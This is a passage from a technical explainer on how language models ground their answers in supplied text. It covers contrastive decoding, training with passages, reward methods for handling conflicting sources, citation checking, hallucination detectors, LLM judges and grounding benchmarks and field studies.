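| Factorized contrastive decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 |

Doubling the strength of context-aware decoding increased its loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

### Versions that adapt to the text

AdaCAD sets the strength separately for each token, according to how much the text changes the model's probabilities. If the text changes nothing, the strength is zero. One measure of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. In the World Cup example, with only two candidates, it is about 0.13, below the 0.2 required for "Three" to win, so "Two" would still win. Keeping the strength low when the probabilities change little protects ordinary answers, but it also helps explain why AdaCAD gains less when the passage contradicts the model.

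Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, go further and let the software ignore the text altogether. They were concerned about passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. In one example, a model correctly dates the normalisation of relations between the US and China to 1 January 1979. Given a passage that mentions a major announcement in 1978, it answers "1978". For each token, their method works as follows:

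1. If the probabilities with and without the text are similar, and the model is fairly confident without the text, use the logits without the text.
2. Otherwise, if the model has even a slight preference with the text, use the logits with the text.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method like the ones above.

The software reached the third step for only 1% to 2% of tokens, so the method is mostly a switch between the two sources. It can choose the wrong one. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the answer it contains from 10% to 60% and lowers the probability of the memorised answer from 90% to 40%. At the researchers' settings, these probabilities still count as similar, so the software uses the memorised answer. That may be reasonable for a general-knowledge question, but it is a mistake if the user asked what the passage says.

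The size of the benefit is unclear. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 66.0% of the questions with misleading passages when it used the method, and 36.2% when it used the passages normally. But in a follow-up on 100 such questions, the figures were 31% and 29%. In Lee, Park and Lim's comparison, the method's average over contradicting and ordinary passages was only about 0.2 points above ordinary sampling.

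Lee, Park and Lim's own method, factorized contrastive decoding, separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of the passage. The model runs on the full prompt and on two altered copies. One copy tells it to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and the other contains an unrelated passage. The score for each token is

score = L + 1.0 × (L − L₁) + 0.5 × (L − L₂)

where L is the log-probability with the full prompt, L₁ the log-probability with the opposite instruction, and L₂ the log-probability with the unrelated passage. The instruction gets the larger weight because it matters mostly when there is a conflict. When the researchers replaced contradicting passages with agreeing ones, the typical effect of the instruction fell by 59% and that of the passage by only 31%. A strong push on the instruction therefore does little to answers on which both sources agree.

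With the stricter prompt, the decoding method scored 66.8 on NQ-Swap and 72.1% on FaithEval, higher than either change achieved alone. It also increased the share of "unknown" replies to unanswerable FaithEval questions from 44.1% to 50.0%.

The method takes about 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling to generate an answer. The tests used short or multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how well it works in a long report. Like the other decoding methods, it still repeats false passages and needs the model's probabilities for every candidate token. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run their method on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's service doesn't provide those probabilities.

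### Training with supplied text

Developers can instead train the model to use supplied text habitually. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this training in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They trained two copies of each of three pretrained models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 29,000 instructions and responses. The only difference was that one copy's training data also included relevant passages, each placed just before the sentence it supported. The researchers then tested both copies on 11 datasets with passages supplied.

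| Base model | All 11 datasets: trained without passages | All 11 datasets: trained with passages | Altered facts: trained without passages | Altered facts: trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The last two columns come from one of the 11 datasets, in which the passages contradict well-known facts and the passage's answer counts as correct. The gains on that dataset were much larger than average. Scores fell on a few datasets, including one on which Llama 2 dropped from 69.8 to 60.2.

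The copies trained with passages did worse on closed-book questions. To find out why, the researchers trained further copies on invented facts that contradicted what the model had already learned. The copy trained only on questions and answers memorised the invented facts and forgot more of the real ones. The copy trained with supporting passages memorised less, presumably because it could predict the answer from the passage without storing it. The choice of text to predict in training also matters. When Llama 3.1 was trained to predict the words of the passages as well as the answers, its score on altered facts fell from 72.3 to 47.0.

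Many assistants have to answer both with and without documents. With the amount of training data held constant, a single model balanced the two best when half its training examples included passages. Using two models and choosing between them did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6 for the best mixed model. A second model takes more resources, although small add-ons to one shared model gave a similar pattern. The choice depended only on whether the request included a passage, so a visitor who uploads the museum leaflet and then asks a general question about the Berlin Wall would get the model that relies on the leaflet, including its wrong date.

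Adding AdaCAD to the copies trained with passages raised Llama 3.1's score on the altered facts from 72.3 to 84.7 but lowered Llama 2's from 75.1 to 73.3.

### Why rewarding obedience makes a model credulous

A model that scores high on altered facts repeats falsehoods when a passage contains them. This is the right behaviour when a user asks what the passage says, but it is too trusting when the user asks a general-knowledge question. Lee, Yoon and colleagues assume throughout that the supplied text is reliable and relevant.

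Training can only teach distinctions that affect the reward. If the passage's answer earns the reward in every example, a model that always copies the passage gets the full reward. Training therefore doesn't teach it to use signs that a passage is wrong, such as an absurd claim or a conflict with its trained knowledge. When a web search later returns a false page, the model copies the page's answer.

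Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *ReCon*. They tested several methods, including Trustworthy-Alignment, which trains a model on altered passages and rewards it for preferring the passage's answer to its own, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On RAMDocs, a test with varied kinds of conflicting evidence that neither method had trained on, Trustworthy-Alignment scored lower than ordinary reinforcement learning with all three models (47.6 against 53.3 with Qwen2.5-7B). But it did better on questions that combine facts from several documents, scoring 29.7 against 26.9 on HotpotQA, so the preference for the text isn't harmful everywhere.

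### Rewarding the right choice of source

A developer can include false passages in the training data and reward the true answer. This sounds sufficient, but the standard method, GRPO, often learns nothing from such examples. As in the training to decline, it compares each sampled answer with the others to the same question. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer:

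advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a passage is false and all four sampled answers repeat it, every reward is 0. Every advantage is then 0 too, so the model doesn't change.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a method that adds answers the model wrote without the passage. If three of four such answers are right, the eight rewards now average 0.375, with a standard deviation of 0.484. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and a wrong one has −0.77. The method then puts the false passage back into the prompt and makes the right closed-book answers more likely with that prompt. It also trains the model to answer well without a passage and to use passages that help.

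Because passages often help, training could still make the model rely less on its own knowledge. The method therefore reduces the penalty for wrong closed-book answers, multiplying it by a factor that it adjusts during training. In one run, the factor reached its minimum of 0.01 within eight steps, which nearly removed the penalty. On one set of questions whose answers the model knew but whose passages were false, accuracy was 79.6% with this adjustment and 52.2% without it.

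The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. Half of the passages in the training data for the first five rows were false.

| Questions and passages | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, true passages | 65.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| Several steps, false passages | 13.5 | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| One step, true passages | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
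| One step, false passages | 11.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| Passages that contradict each other | 59.5 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Pharmacists' exam, irrelevant passages | 62.2 | 66.5 | 67.6 |

The gain is large for multi-step questions with false passages and small elsewhere. On one-step questions with false passages, the trained model still did worse than the untrained model with no passage, which got 32.3% right. Compared with GRPO, the method lost 2.5 points on multi-step questions with true passages, and 4.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B, although Lin and colleagues claim that it does no harm when the text is accurate. They report that giving more weight to answers written with the passage closes this gap and keeps most of the benefit.

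This training rewards the true answer, so it suits general-knowledge questions. If a developer applied the same reward to "What date does the leaflet give?", the model would learn to correct the leaflet's date when it should report the date as printed. The training data needs both kinds of request, each with a reward based on the source the answer should follow.

It should also include documents that contradict each other. However, the kinds of conflict that the model nearly always gets wrong have little influence on training, even though the model needs the most practice with them. This is because the average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)) when a share p of the sampled answers is right, which gives 0.98 when two answers out of five are right and 0 when none are.

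ReCon corrects for this by tracking the average separately for conflicts between documents and for conflicts with trained knowledge. When one average is clearly lower, the software takes recent questions of that kind on which all five answers failed. It picks a failed attempt in which the model was uncertain and close to preferring the right answer. It then goes back to a point where the model's uncertainty jumped and samples new continuations from there. These F1 scores are for Qwen2.5-7B:

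| Method | Conflicts between documents | Conflicts with trained knowledge | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 53.3 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 54.3 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 58.7 |

Knowledgeable-R1 improved on the conflicts it was built for and got worse on the others. Training on one kind of conflict and then the other didn't solve the problem either. A model trained first on conflicts between documents scored only 70.8 on them by the end. Sampling extra answers from the beginning, without choosing where to branch, gave a score of 77.5 on the first two kinds combined, compared with 82.8 for the full method.

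ReCon requires a label for the kind of conflict in each training example, and its extra sampling adds computation. Ma and colleagues ran it on eight data-centre GPUs with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B, Knowledgeable-R1 still scored slightly higher than ReCon on conflicts with trained knowledge, at 77.9 against 77.0.

### How an answer gets its citations

Citations let readers check an answer against its sources. An assistant can attach them while it writes or look for sources afterwards.

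An operator can have the model cite sources as it writes by numbering the supplied passages and asking for a passage number after each statement. This adds only a few tokens, and the model has the passage available as it writes the sentence. But the model predicts the number like any other token, so the number doesn't record where the words came from. A model can write a sentence from trained knowledge and then add the number of the passage that looks most relevant. Lee, Yoon and colleagues' training format places each passage right before the sentence it supports. It scored about the same as putting all the passages in the prompt, averaging 61.5 against 61.2 over the 11 datasets, though their tests measured answers and not citations.

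The other approach starts from a finished draft. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a research-and-revise workflow in which a system generates questions about different parts of the draft, searches for evidence on each, and revises whatever the evidence contradicts. This works even if the model wrote the draft without consulting sources, and it can correct mistakes as well as add references. It takes more work, since a draft with ten claims may need ten searches and ten comparisons. The search can also return a page that repeats the model's mistake, or one with an error that leads the system to replace a true statement with a false one.

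Sources found after a model answers show that someone else has made the claim, but not why the model made it. This may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is right. It matters when an assistant should answer only from a company's policy, because a page on another employer's website could appear to support a rule the company doesn't have.

With either approach, an assistant can cite a real document that doesn't support its sentence. For example, the online shop's assistant writes, "You have 30 days to return the kettle, and we deduct a 10% restocking fee," and cites the returns section of the policy. That section includes the 30-day limit but no fee, although the citation appears to cover both claims.

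A search can cause the same problem because it looks for text on the same subject. If the sentence is "You have 60 days to return it", the search may return a passage that allows 30 days as the best match, even though the two contradict each other. The model can also overstate a source, for example by turning "refunds may take five days" into "refunds take five days", or cite last year's policy for this year's rule.

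Software can prevent invented references by accepting only the numbers of passages that the assistant received, but a valid number may still point to a passage that doesn't support the claim. In the kettle answer, separate citations for the 30 days and the fee, each with a short quotation, would make the unsupported fee easier to notice. The assistant would find no sentence in the policy to quote for the fee, and a text search would catch an invented one.

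## Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer with a valid citation after every sentence can still contain unsupported statements, so a tester has to check the statements themselves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which makes sense on its own.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the supplied text that comes closest to it.
3. Judge whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim too.
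4. Check the claim's truth separately, against a source other than the supplied text.

For the online shop, the last step means asking someone who works there.

### Six claims about a kettle

Suppose the shop is British and its returns policy has three numbered passages. The first allows returns within 30 days of delivery, the second gives the warehouse in Mill Lane as the address, and the third promises a refund to the card the customer paid with. As before, the warehouse has moved and the shop charges no fees. A customer asks how to return a kettle, and the assistant replies:

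> You have 30 days from delivery to return the kettle (passage 1). Send it to the warehouse in Mill Lane (passage 1). We refund the card you paid with, usually within a few working days, less a 10% restocking fee (passage 3). By law, you can also cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery (passage 1).

These four sentences contain six claims.

| Claim | Grounded | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has 30 days from delivery to return the kettle | Yes | Yes |
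| The kettle should go to the warehouse in Mill Lane | Yes | No |
| The shop refunds the card the customer paid with | Yes | Yes |
| The refund usually takes a few working days | No | Yes |
| The shop deducts a 10% restocking fee | No | No |
| The law allows cancellation within 14 days of delivery | No | Yes |

Three of the six claims are grounded (50%) and four are accurate (67%). Only one of the four citations supports its whole sentence (25%). The Mill Lane sentence cites passage 1, but the address is in passage 2. Passage 3 supports the refund to the card but not the timing or the fee, and passage 1 doesn't mention the law.

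All three percentages weight each claim or citation equally, although the fee and the old address could cost the customer money and the wrong passage number probably won't. Like other checks of single claims, they also miss omissions, such as leaving out a condition that returned items must be unused.

When splitting an answer into claims, the tester has to keep words like "usually", because "The refund takes a few working days" is a stronger claim than the same sentence with "usually" in it. A single claim can also be wrong in more than one way. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article in which the police investigate Philips and let it continue operating, and a summary in which the police order Amazon to stop operating. Marking the summary's claim "unsupported" doesn't show that both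 the company and the order are wrong, so the researchers recommend writing a short description of each error instead.

### How automatic checkers work

A person can check six claims in a few minutes, but a company with thousands of answers a day needs software to check most of them. There are three common kinds.

An entailment model is a fairly small neural network, trained on pairs of texts, that estimates the probability that a claim follows from a passage. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) describes a checker built around such a model. The checker splits the answer into claims and drops greetings, titles and other text that states no facts. It also splits the documents into chunks, picks the most relevant chunks for each claim, and uses the model to score each pair of claim and chunk. When it combines the scores, it gives extra weight to the low ones, so that one unsupported claim, such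 as an invented fee, noticeably lowers the overall score even when the other claims are supported.

Entailment models take little compute to run, but many of them can read only a short text at a time, and they do poorly when a claim follows from the text only after some reasoning. The length limit has partial solutions. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, built a small model that processes a long text in pieces and combines the results. On their dataset, it was more accurate and much faster than the checkers based on large language models.

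A language-model judge is a general model prompted to compare an answer with a document or a reference answer. It can combine facts from several pages and explain its verdict. But it costs more to run, and its own trained knowledge can affect the verdict.

The third kind, like Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check, repeats a question and treats disagreement as a warning. One version, semantic entropy, is among the methods that the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites. The software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

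entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If nine of ten answers give 30 days and one gives 14, the entropy is about 0.33. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five different periods, it is about 1.61, which suggests guessing. This works without any document, so it suits closed-book questions. But an assistant that invents the same 10% fee every time has an entropy of zero.

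Checkers can flag so few answers that they miss most of the hallucinated ones. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, an online table of benchmark results from March 2026, lists each checker's precision (the share of flagged answers that contained a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the checker flagged). A detector from the company Vectara had a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 14.3%. These figures are rough because the table gives few details of the tests. Still, a checker with recall this low would miss roughly three quarters or more of the hallucinated answers, so a clean report from it is weak evidence that an assistant is reliable.

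### Why true additions get past a judge

To find out which errors language-model judges miss, Peisakhovsky and colleagues collected 1,405 documents with summaries and described all 2,131 statements in the summaries that the documents didn't support. People miss many such errors too. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had judged consistent with their documents, 128 contained errors.

The researchers then had four models from 2024 list the errors in each summary. The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it reasoned step by step before listing them. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real.

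In a sample of 150 missed errors per model, the most common type for all four models was a true statement that the document didn't contain. In one example, the document mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, which a reader couldn't learn from the document.

The judge probably misses true additions because they match its trained knowledge, even though the document lacks them. To test this, the researchers had people replace the true additions with similar false ones, such as another asteroid's name. The judge then caught 88.1% of the false ones. The sample contained only errors that a judge had missed once, so a second attempt might have caught some of the originals too, but probably far fewer.

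Judges also raised false alarms, mostly of two kinds. They flagged statements that followed from the document by a simple deduction, or they flagged omissions from the summary, even though the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained.

When the models had to split each summary into single claims and check them separately, their average F1 score was 0.55, compared with 0.60 when they reasoned freely about the whole summary. Most of the gap comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 0.57 to 0.42. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored about the same with either method. A team can easily try both on its own examples.

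How a tester words the task also matters. The judges were better at deciding whether a summary had any errors when they first had to list them all. When asked only for a yes or a no, they missed the errors in more of the bad summaries.

### Judges that overrule the reference answer

Many tests give the judge a reference answer, and the judge only has to decide whether the assistant's answer matches it. This should be easier than reading a document, but GPT-4o rejected the motor-oil remedy for toothache even though the reference supported it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges for this failure.

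They took questions from four datasets and swapped the reference answer for a wrong one. For example, in a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper (a plausible swap), or Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer (a random swap). Each judge graded two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. It had to accept the answer that matched the reference in the prompt, whether or not that answer was true.

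The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did worst.

| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Original reference | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
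| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Half of the verdicts should be "correct" and half "incorrect", so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o did no better than that with random swaps. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that plainly matched the swapped reference.

The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers instead swapped in an answer that agreed with what the judge had learned in training, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The drop was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models learn less well.

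Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only in some cases. On SciQ with random swaps, more direct instructions reduced its drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The step-by-step request did help with plausible swaps.

Lee and colleagues present this as a basic limitation of current judges that larger models don't overcome. But in their own tests, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. The choice of judge therefore matters more than the wording of its prompt, at least in these tests.

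A judge that relies on its own knowledge partly measures accuracy when it should measure grounding. It accepts true claims that are missing from the source and rejects false claims that the source supports. In the kettle answer, it might well accept the claim about the 14-day legal right. It would judge the Mill Lane claim correctly, because no model has learned where this shop's warehouse is. A team can test for the problem by altering a few well-known facts in its documents and checking whether the judge still accepts answers that repeat the altered versions.

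### FACTS Grounding

Public benchmarks use these checkers to compare models. In FACTS Grounding, a model is instructed to answer a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), Jacovi, Wang and colleagues had people write 1,719 such prompts on subjects including finance, medicine and law. Half the prompts are private so that developers can't train on them.

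A response fails if even one factual claim in it lacks support in the prompt. It also fails if it avoids the request. For instance, a user might ask why a company's revenue fell, and the model might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. That reply is supported by the prompt but useless, and without the second rule a model could score well by being vague.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts for version 2 but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It also added tests of closed-book questions, web search and images. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, but their scores were too close to rank because each has a 95% interval of about two points either way. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%.

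These scores don't mean that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contained an invention. The researchers tried the judges on 320 responses that people had labelled, of which about 79% were grounded. Working back from the published precision and recall gives these rates:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly rejected | All responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 27% | 64% |
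| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 17% | 77% |

On average, the judges accepted about 70% of the responses as grounded, when 79% actually were. Accepting every response would have given more correct verdicts than either judge did, but would have caught no errors. The researchers chose the judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising grounded and ungrounded responses equally, and both scored about 65 out of 100. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding large differences between models than for estimating a model's error rate.

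The prompt can greatly affect how many ungrounded responses a judge misses. In version 1, GPT-4o missed 32% of them with the best of seven prompts and 98% with the worst.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, which sells RAG software, asks models to summarise articles and checks the summaries with HHEM, its own detector. The November 2025 version of this test has about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, roughly half of them technical or otherwise complex. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and inference and limits each summary to 20% of the article's length.

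HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. If a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate and separately reports the share of articles the model summarised. A low rate is therefore impressive only if the model summarised nearly every article.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. If HHEM misses as many hallucinations as the Vectara detector in Wizwand's table, the true rates are much higher.

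### The Harvey legal benchmark

Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, agents do 120 legal tasks in 24 practice areas. A typical task is to read the contracts in an acquisition and write a report on which of them restrict a change of ownership.

Three judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade each document against a list of criteria. A task's score is the share of judges who find that the document meets every criterion. A separate check compares the document with the case files. A single hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point reduces the score to zero, but minor errors don't affect it.

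These are some of the results from early December 2026:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

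The scores are low mainly because a document has to meet every criterion. If a task had 30 criteria and a model met each one independently 94.4% of the time, it would meet all of them in about 18% of tasks.

Among the top 15 models, Meta's Muse Spark met the most criteria but also had the highest number of material hallucinations. If these were spread randomly across its documents, only about 19% would have none, compared with 97% for a model with 0.03 per task. GPT-6 Astra had almost no hallucinations but missed more criteria, and its score was nearly the same as Muse Spark's. A law firm would want to know whether a model's main problem was hallucinations or missed criteria, so the two middle columns are more informative than the score.

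Claude Fable 5 led the original version, which had no hallucination check, with 14.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. The tasks and judges have since changed, so Fable 5.2's lower score of 7.2% doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

### Why the rankings differ

Each benchmark counts something different as an error:

| Benchmark | What the model writes | What counts as a failure | What happens if it declines |
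|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | A long answer about a document | One unsupported claim, or an answer that avoids the request | It fails |
| Vectara | A short summary | A detector score below 0.5 | The article is left out of the rate |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | A legal document | One missed criterion or one material hallucination | It misses the criteria |

Length alone can change how models rank. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims will contain at least one unsupported claim about 5% of the time, and an answer with 50 claims will about 40% of the time. A model that writes short, plain summaries therefore has an advantage on Vectara's leaderboard, but it would miss criteria on the Harvey benchmark.

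The rules on inference differ too. Vectara's prompt forbids it, whereas many FACTS requests require the model to combine and compare information. This may partly explain why GPT-5 came close to the top on FACTS Grounding but had a rate above 10% on Vectara, since a model trained to reason may add its own conclusions. The benchmarks also use different checkers, so some of the difference could come from the checkers' mistakes.

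Knowing more facts is a separate ability from grounding answers in supplied text. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions and 55% fewer with web search, but scored about five points lower on grounding. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the closed-book test AA-Omniscience but is 13th on the Harvey benchmark. An operator whose assistant answers from company documents should give little weight to closed-book scores.

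### How many answers to check

A sample of 100 answers from each version of an assistant is too small to show reliably whether the share of answers with an unsupported claim has fallen from 4% to 2%. A version with a true rate of 2% will produce four or more such answers in about 14% of samples of that size, and a version with a true rate of 4% will produce two or fewer in about 23%.

The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each version is

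n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 2% and 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 answers from each version.

Giving both versions the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the other version also gets wrong half of the questions that the better version misses, about 780 questions are enough.

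These numbers assume perfect checking. Suppose the team instead uses a judge like GPT-5 in the FACTS test, which caught 68% of the bad responses and wrongly rejected 27% of the good ones. The judge would flag about 28% of the answers from the better version and 29% from the worse one, so the team would need about 49,000 answers from each to detect the difference. If people reviewed every flagged answer and removed the false alarms, about 1,700 answers from each version would be enough, and people would have to read only about 490 of each 1,700.

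## Testing an assistant in real use

Most grounding benchmarks give the model the document it needs. In real use, an assistant often has to find the text itself, and a lawyer, doctor or news reader has to notice if the answer is wrong. Four field studies tested finished products in conditions closer to real use.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools built on RAG in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC examined answers about current affairs in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on a tool that summarises patient records. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gives the first results of its benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

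| | Legal research | News | Hospital records | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the testers asked** | 202 legal questions, some with false premises | 30 core news questions, in 14 languages | 706 summaries, covering 445 patient encounters | 22 questions, every day for ten weeks |
| **Text the system had** | The makers' legal databases | The web, including the broadcasters' own articles | On average, 5.8% of the patient's notes | Whatever each chatbot found |
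| **Who judged** | People with legal training | Journalists | A program, which physicians checked on five summaries | Fact-checkers and data scientists |
| **What counted as an error** | A false statement, or a citation to a source that doesn't support it | A significant problem with accuracy, sourcing, context or the separation of fact and opinion | A fact that the program flagged as hallucinated | A lapse in factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency or civic responsibility |
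| **Result** | 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool | 45% of answers | 11.79% of facts | Many reliable answers, with recurring weaknesses |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which system is the most reliable. The hospital figure is a share of individual facts, although "twelve percent of time" sounds like one summary in eight. The program checked 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about 60 per summary, so it flagged about seven in the average summary.

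Other medical studies show how much a hallucination rate depends on whether it is counted per document or per sentence. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who found them in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 37-sentence note would have a 42% chance of containing at least one, so the two figures could describe equally good systems.

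An operator also needs to know what caused each error. The search may have retrieved the wrong passage, or the model may have misread the right one, filled a gap with trained knowledge or relied on a false source. Each cause needs a different fix, and the four studies' methods differ in how well they separate these causes.

### Legal research tools

Some sellers of legal research tools had advertised RAG as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues wrote their questions and scoring rules before running the test. The questions included general research questions, questions about a particular place or time, simple factual questions and questions with a false premise.

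Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations, but by much less than advertised.

Lexis+ AI performed better than Ask Practical Law AI, despite their similar hallucination rates. It answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, either by declining or by giving no proper support. Since some of its other answers contained hallucinations, at most 23% were complete and accurate. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with over two fifths of Ask Practical Law AI's.

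This study sorted errors by cause most thoroughly, because the tools cite documents that a lawyer can read. The researchers separated poor retrieval, legal authority that didn't apply, faulty reasoning and agreement with a user's mistake. When they asked what standard applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution, Lexis+ AI gave one from a case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. They also asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage. She had joined the decision, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the question's false premise and explained why she had dissented.

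Even here, some causes remain uncertain. The overruled standard appears in decades of legal writing, so the model may have produced it from its training and then cited a case that matched. The researchers could read the citations but couldn't see everything each tool had retrieved, or what its model would have answered without retrieved text.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools date from 2024. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a study in which three other legal tools and ChatGPT scored higher than a group of lawyers on legal research. The study left out the Lexis and Westlaw tools, so it doesn't show how much they have improved.

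### News questions

For the EBU and BBC study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. Broadcasters that normally block these assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which gave the assistants access to many of the relevant articles. The prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

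The headline figure of 45% includes answers with sourcing problems as well as inaccurate ones. About 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution. An answer could have both. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions, so they rarely avoided an error by admitting they didn't know.

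Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV. The model may have answered from its weights without searching, received an old page from the search, or received a current article and still given its trained answer. The journalists saw only the finished answer and its links, so they couldn't tell which of these had happened. For the same reason, they couldn't tell why a link didn't support the statement it was cited for.

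### Summaries of hospital records

The hospital preprint evaluates Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into the patient-record software that Epic sells to hospitals. A seven-hospital health system used the tool. The researchers' program split each summary into individual facts and checked each one.

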